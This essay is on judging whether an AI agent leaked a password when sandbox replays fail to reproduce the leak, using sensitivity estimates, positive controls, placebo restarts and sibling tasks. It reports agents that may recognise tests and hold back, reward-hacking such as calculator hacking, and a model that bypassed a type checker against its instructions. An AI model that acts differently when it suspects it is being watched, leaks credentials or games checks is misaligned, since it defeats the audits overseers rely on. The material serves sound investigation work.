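How much a failed reproduction shows depends on the procedure's sensitivity, which is the probability that it reproduces the behaviour if the agent is disposed to it. If the procedure would expose a leaky agent 99 times in 100, a failed reproduction is strong evidence of innocence, but if it would expose one only 3 times in 10, the reproduction will probably fail whether or not the agent leaks.

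### How often a leaky agent passes

Assume for now that the accusation is true. The agent will leak in at least one of *n* replays only if three conditions hold:

- The reconstruction contains the trigger. This has probability *f*.
- The agent doesn't suspect a test and hold back. If it does so with probability *d*, this condition holds with probability 1 − *d*.
- At least one run produces a leak. If the other two conditions hold, each run leaks with probability *p*, so all *n* runs stay clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

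Multiplying the three probabilities gives the sensitivity, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of a clean result:

sensitivity = *f*(1 − *d*)[1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

probability of no reproduction = 1 − *f*(1 − *d*)[1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Suppose *f* is 0.6, *d* is 0.5, *p* is 0.2 and *n* is 20. The chance of at least one leak under good conditions is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. But conditions are good only 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time, so the sensitivity is just under 30%, and a leaky agent passes about 70% of the time.

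Suppose also that the company thought the accusation 50% likely before the replays, and that an innocent agent never leaks in the sandbox. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the accusation is true after 20 clean runs is

0.5 × 0.703 ÷ (0.5 × 0.703 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 41%

In a perfect replay (*f* = 1, *d* = 0), a leaky agent would pass only 1.2% of the time, and the same result would lower the probability to about 1%.

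| Clean runs | Probability of the accusation, imperfect replay | Probability of the accusation, perfect replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 44% |
| 5 | 44% | 25% |
| 20 | 41% | 1% |
| 100 | 41% | below 0.1% |

With the imperfect replay, the last 80 runs add almost nothing. All the runs start from the same snapshot in the same sandbox, so if the investigators left out the login refusals that triggered the leak, the refusals are missing from every run, and an implausible host name in the restored history appears in every run too. More runs can make up for chance in the model's sampling, but they can't raise the sensitivity above *f*(1 − *d*).

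Some suspicion varies from run to run, because a model may notice a clue in one run and overlook it in the next. If the agent had an independent 50% chance of holding back in each run, 20 clean runs would reduce the probability that the accusation is true to about 32%. The actual probability is probably between 32% and the 41% for suspicion that affects every run alike.

The company may therefore learn more by spreading its 20 runs over several reconstructions. If it ran five reconstructions four times each, and each had an independent chance of containing the trigger and of arousing the agent's suspicion, a clean result would reduce the probability to about 27%. That estimate is optimistic, because a detail missing from the logs will be missing from all five reconstructions.

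The clean replay slightly lowered the probability that the agent is guilty, to 41%, so the agent is more likely innocent than guilty. If only one in ten of the watchdog's alarms of this kind had proved correct, the probability would have started at 10%, and the same clean result would have reduced it to about 7%.

### When the sandbox makes the behaviour rarer

Even when a replay contains the trigger and the agent does not suspect a test, the behaviour can appear less often than in live work. Williams and colleagues found calculator hacking in 35.2 of every 100,000 real turns but had predicted only 1.7 from their replays, mainly because the replay system did not match the real one.

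An investigator might check 10,000 replayed turns for this behaviour and find none. If the replays showed it at the real rate, the chance of finding none would be (1 − 0.000352)^10,000, or about 3%, so the investigator might reasonably consider the model cleared. But if the replay system shows the behaviour only at the forecast rate, the chance is about 84%. In that case, an investigator who started from even odds should still think it 46% likely that the model has the behaviour, not 3%.

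Replaying a model from its own history removes part of this error. Even so, the replay rate for calculator hacking would have been at most about 4.4 per 100,000 turns, so a replay of 10,000 turns would have had at least a 64% chance of finding no cases of it.

More runs help with this problem, because the behaviour is rarer but not absent. The investigator would need about 8,500 turns at the real rate, or about 176,000 at the forecast rate, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. But a company can allow for the difference between the two rates only if it has measured it.

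### A clean replay against a good log

Everything so far concerns the agent's tendencies. The event claim rests mainly on records, and a failed replay does little to weaken good ones.

Suppose a network log kept on a separate machine shows the transfer, and investigators put the event claim at 99% before running any replay. A clean result from a procedure with 30% sensitivity multiplies the odds by about 0.7, from 99 to 1 to about 69 to 1, which leaves the event claim 98.6% likely.

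A perfect replay might not change this much either. If the agent leaks in one in a hundred such situations, there is an 82% chance that 20 perfect replays will all be clean. The company should then conclude that the leak was probably rare, which matters a great deal for the agent on the other servers, but the transfer still happened.

A replay can be stronger evidence about the event claim when the log establishes what happened but not who did it. For example, the engineer and the agent may have been using the same account, so the command history doesn't show which of them issued the command. If the replay is known to have high sensitivity and the agent never issues the command in it, the agent is less likely to have issued it that night. The company should then examine the engineer's session more closely before it blames the agent.

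### Whether anyone can refute the accusation

A defender of the agent can raise the serious objection that, by this reasoning, no replay could ever clear the agent. Whenever a replay fails to reproduce the misbehavior, the accuser can answer that the trigger was missing or that the agent recognized the test, and no number of clean runs rules out either possibility. The Linux kernel's requirement for a working reproducer at least protects people from claims that can't be disproved.

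The objection is right about anyone who picks *f* and *d* after seeing the result, since an accuser who can set *f* near 0 and *d* near 1 can maintain the accusation against any evidence. But a failed reproduction counts against the accusation by an amount that depends on the sensitivity, which investigators can measure. They can also ask the watchdog's owner to approve the reconstruction before the runs begin, so that complaints about a missing trigger come before the result.

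The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to replay cases known to be genuine, called positive controls. Suppose the company has 12 earlier leaks that its network logs confirm. It rebuilds each one with the same methods, runs it 20 times, and reproduces 9 of the 12. It therefore estimates sensitivity at 75%, and a clean result in the disputed case lowers the probability of guilt from 50% to 20%. With only 12 controls, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%, so the probability of guilt after a clean result could be anywhere from 36% to 5%.

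A failed reproduction is strong evidence of an agent's innocence only if the procedure has been tested on many controls. To lower the probability that the agent caused the leak from 50% to about 5%, the procedure needs a sensitivity of 95%. To show that sensitivity with the usual 95% confidence, the company would have to replay 59 genuine leaks and reproduce every one. Few companies will have 59 confirmed leaks of the same kind.

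Even a few controls are much better than none. Williams and colleagues had one control for their method of finding new kinds of misbehaviour. When they applied the method afterwards to simulated conversations with GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, which had first appeared with that model. They call this "limited positive evidence about sensitivity" because it covers only one behaviour, and a relatively common one.

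If the company has no confirmed leaks, it can instead compare replays of ordinary nights with its logs. If the agent opens password files half as often in the replays as in the logs, the company can, as a rough correction, halve *p* from 0.2 to 0.1. The chance that 20 otherwise good replays are all clean then rises from 1% to 12%. This is a weaker check than positive controls, since a sandbox that reproduces everyday habits well may still fail to reproduce a leak.

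### Restarting with nothing changed

Investigators also need to know how often a recorded outcome recurs when they restore a run and change nothing. The *ReplayRCA* benchmark accounts for this in its scoring. A model identifies the decisive mistake in a failed run and proposes a better action. The researchers check that the restored run matches the record byte for byte, replace the mistake with the better action, and let the agent finish the job five times from that point.

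They also run a placebo. They restore the same state, carry out the agent's own original action, and again let it finish five times. The score is the difference:

causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

When the researchers chose steps at random and repeated the original action, the agents succeeded in 27.7% of continuations, although all 62 original runs had failed. Without this placebo, a diagnosis would get credit for successes that the agent would have had anyway.

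This recurrence rate measures sensitivity, but for failures instead of misconduct. The 62 runs were also chosen for stability. The researchers started with 78 failures, all on tasks the agent had failed in at least two of three attempts. They dropped 16 because the agent succeeded in more than 20% of restarts from just before its first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email.

The choice of restart point can also change the result. In one run, an agent handling a complaint about late deliveries issued several refunds and then, at step 43, sent an email that failed the automatic check. When the researchers repeated that email and let the agent continue, the job failed in four of five attempts. When they restarted one step earlier, with the original refund, it failed in two of five. These numbers are small, but they show why a company should choose the restart point by the same rule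 in its positive controls and in the disputed case.

Reproducible failures were hard to find in a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash. In 210 first attempts at 70 tasks, it produced only three failures that met the two-in-three rule. On restart, it succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time, so none was stable enough to keep. A recorded failure can therefore be genuine even if most replays don't reproduce it.

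These tests all ran in one simulated back office with a fixed set of tools, where the researchers could restore everything the agent had seen. The agents ran on small models, and their mistakes were unintentional. The recurrence rates therefore don't apply to cases of leaked passwords, but a company that has to make up parts of the state of outside systems should not assume that its restarts are more faithful than the researchers'.

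### Careless and careful agents

The company's positive controls are 12 confirmed leaks that it caught, so they probably come mostly from agents that made little effort to hide. This bias is hard to remove. An agent that never considers whether it is being tested will leak in a sandbox much as it does elsewhere. The measured sensitivity of 75% therefore probably applies to careless agents and overstates the chance of exposing a careful one.

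If a careful agent would recognise the replay and hold back half the time, the sensitivity for that agent is only about 37%. A clean result would then reduce a 50% chance of guilt to 38%, not 20%. The models that Anthropic trained as saboteurs to test its audits have the same limitation when used as controls, because nobody trained them to conceal what they did.

Researchers can try to build harder controls. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes training a model to be covertly misaligned and then trying to incriminate it. It also suggests testing the investigators' methods on two models that take the same harmful action, one deliberately and one by mistake. The methods should incriminate only the first model.

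The post describes a rough version based on an existing test in which an agent has to pay back a friend. One model has secret instructions to send the money to "jack.thompsom", an address one letter away from the friend's. The other pays the friend, and the researchers then change the friend's name to end in "m" throughout its history. A useful procedure would find the first model guilty and the second innocent, even though both histories contain the same suspicious payment.

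Even a control trained to hide will hide only in ways its trainers thought of, so some uncertainty about careful agents always remains. That uncertainty shouldn't make the accusation impossible to refute. If the accuser says the agent is too careful for the replay to catch, the record should show some sign of care, such as an edited log or a check for monitoring before step 40. The payments agent allegedly sent a live password out in full view of a watchdog. If it was that careless during the incident, there should be some explanation for why it became careful in the sandbox. It may have believed that the incident was real and the replay was not, but investigators can look for evidence of that too.

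### Changing the situation to test an explanation

Investigators can test an explanation of what the agent did without repeating the original incident exactly. They work out what the explanation implies for slightly different situations, then run those. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this kind of investigation "model forensics". *Why did my model do that*, an earlier Alignment Forum post, describes its purpose as incriminating or exonerating a model caught in a suspicious act. The post's example is a coding agent that puts a bug in the code that monitors it, which could be sabotage or confusion.

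In one case, researchers told the model Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic type checker (a tool that looks for mismatched kinds of data) to a software library and commit the change. The library already contained many type errors, so the checker blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model used a workaround that broke its instructions instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning often mentioned how much work the fixes would take, which suggested that it was trying to avoid that work.

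The researchers tested whether the model was lazy or had misunderstood its instructions by checking a prediction from each explanation. A lazy model should take the shortcut less often as the number of errors falls, and this model did. A model that had misunderstood should sometimes say, when asked about the same situation in the third person, that one ought to leave the errors alone, but this model never said so. Both results support laziness over a misunderstanding.

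They then asked whether the model knew that its user would disapprove. If so, it might try to hide the shortcut. They let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and expected it to pick a narrow review more often after cheating, but it never did. The post lists several explanations that would make this result less reassuring than it looks. The model may have suspected a test, found the choice confusing, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to cover it up.

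The post therefore advises researchers to change their minds very little when a prediction fails, unless they have a strong reason, such as a positive control, to think the test would have worked. The review test's sensitivity is unknown. One way to measure it would be to instruct the model to conceal its shortcut and see whether it then chooses the narrow review. If it didn't, the original result would be almost no evidence against the prediction.

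*Model Incrimination* uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence, because nobody can observe a model's reasons directly. Experiments are independent only if they can go wrong in different ways. A prefix replay, a rerun and a direct question to the model are not three independent tests if the same fake host name appears in all of them.

Changing the situation can also introduce errors. Suppose the payments company deletes the engineer's plea for speed and the leak rate stays the same. It might conclude that urgency played no part, even though the outage alerts still in the context are urgent enough to cause the leaks by themselves. It would have to remove both the plea and the alerts to test whether urgency mattered. A change can also have side effects. For example, deleting the plea might also delete the only mention of whom the agent should ask for help.

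### Keeping the trigger and changing everything else

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated way to test such explanations. After an agent fails a task, a language model proposes the cause, including the condition that triggered the error. The system then builds "sibling" tasks that keep this condition but change details such as the subject, the data or the output format. If an agent analysed a table but stopped without saving the result, a sibling might ask it to query a database and save the answer in another format. The same agent attempts each sibling, and another model judges whether it makes the same error.

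The explanation then gets one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Siblings tested | Where the error recurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agent behaviour | At least three | At least two-thirds of them |
| Weak | At least three | Some, but fewer than two-thirds |
| Task-specific | At least three | None |
| Unverified | Fewer than three | Any number |

Several recurrences in one sibling count once, so a single badly built task can't produce a verdict of agent behaviour. Of 239 proposed explanations, 119 reached this stage before the search budget ran out. Of these, 48 errors recurred in no sibling, 26 recurred weakly and 20 met the standard for agent behaviour. The other 25 had too few siblings and remained unverified.

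The unverified verdict keeps a missing test from being mistaken for a negative result. Zero recurrences of an error in two siblings is much weaker evidence than zero in ten. Without a separate category, running too few siblings for lack of time or money would produce a finding in the agent's favour, or against it if both siblings happened to go wrong.

Even with three siblings, an error that would recur in 30% of siblings will appear in none of them about a third of the time. "Task-specific" is therefore too confident a label for many of the 48 explanations, and "did not recur in the siblings tested" would be more accurate. The method also depends on the proposed trigger being correct. If the true cause is something else, every sibling may leave it out, and building more will not help.

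Huang and colleagues also had to reject many faulty tasks. In 1,451 rounds of building, 349 candidates failed a basic check, which requires that a known solution pass and that doing nothing fail. A reviewing model rejected another 638 that had passed this check, most often because a shortcut earned the reward without the intended work. A replay sandbox can have similar faults. Before trusting a clean result, the company should run a script that sends the decoy to the outside host and check that it arrives, to confirm that the leak is possible in its sandbox.

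For the payments company, siblings would be other emergencies that share the suspected trigger. If that trigger is login refusals, one sibling might combine the same refusals with a broken stock database, a cloud access key and a different outside host. Leaks in most siblings would support the disposition claim even if replays of the disputed night never produced one, but they would add little to the event claim.

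### When the replay does produce a leak

The calculation above assumed that an innocent agent never leaks in the sandbox. If that were true, a single leak in any replay would prove the accusation. But an innocent agent may leak because of entrapment, faults in the sandbox or a belief that everything is simulated.

The chance of at least one false reproduction grows with the number of runs. If the sandbox causes an innocent agent to leak in 2% of runs, the chance of seeing at least one leak in 20 runs is about one in three.

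Counting the leaks solves much of this problem. An innocent agent that leaks in 2% of runs has a less than 1% chance of leaking three or more times in 20 runs. For an agent that leaks in 20% of runs, the chance is 79%, provided that the trigger is present and the agent does not suspect a test. The company can estimate the innocent rate from replays of emergencies that the agent handled properly. Before it starts the test, it should set the number of leaks it will require.

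A procedure with poor sensitivity can give convincing evidence when it succeeds but only weak evidence when it fails. Suppose it reaches the required number of leaks with 30% of leaky agents and 1% of innocent ones. A positive result multiplies the odds that the agent is leaky by 30, which raises a 50% probability to 97%. A negative result lowers the same 50% only to about 41%.

### Wording the verdict

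"We could not reproduce the behaviour" invites the company's managers to read it as an acquittal, and the watchdog's owner to read it as nothing at all. A useful verdict gives the number of runs and the measured sensitivity. It also treats the event claim and the disposition claim separately. For the disposition claim, the company could use wording like this:

| Finding | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
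| Reproduced, with controls | "The agent sent the decoy in 12 of 20 replays, in none of 20 without the login refusals, and in none of 30 replays of emergencies it had handled properly." |
| Reproduced, without controls | "The agent sent the decoy in 12 of 20 replays. We have not tested whether the sandbox would make an innocent agent do the same." |
| Not reproduced, sensitivity measured | "The agent did not send the decoy in 20 replays. The same procedure reproduced 9 of 12 confirmed leaks, which may have been easier to reproduce than this one." |
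| Not reproduced, sensitivity unknown | "The agent did not send the decoy in 20 replays. We do not know how often this procedure reproduces genuine leaks, so the claim remains unverified." |
| Untested | "We could not restore the server accurately enough to run a replay." |

The event claim should have its own sentence, such as "The network log shows that the server sent the password to the outside host at 02:00, and the agent's recorded command matches the transfer." If the log shows that no transfer took place, the verdict should be that the accusation of a leak is false, whatever the agent did in the replays.

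Williams and colleagues show how to report a negative result along with the assumption it depends on. They planned to search about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour, and they assumed that their audit would notice any that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% would appear 20 times on average in a sample of that size, and fewer than ten times in only 0.5% of such samples. The audit found nothing new, so they could rule out new misbehaviour above that rate if their assumption was correct.

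They had also registered their statistical tests in advance. When they later found an error in a rival method's estimates, they corrected it and reported that their method's advantage had become less certain. The payments company should likewise write down its restart point, the number of runs and its definition of a leak before the first replay, and disclose any later changes.

Whoever issues an "unverified" verdict should name the missing test and set a date by which somebody will either run it or drop the accusation. Otherwise the agent's developer remains under a suspicion that nobody is trying to resolve, and a real leak may go unfixed.
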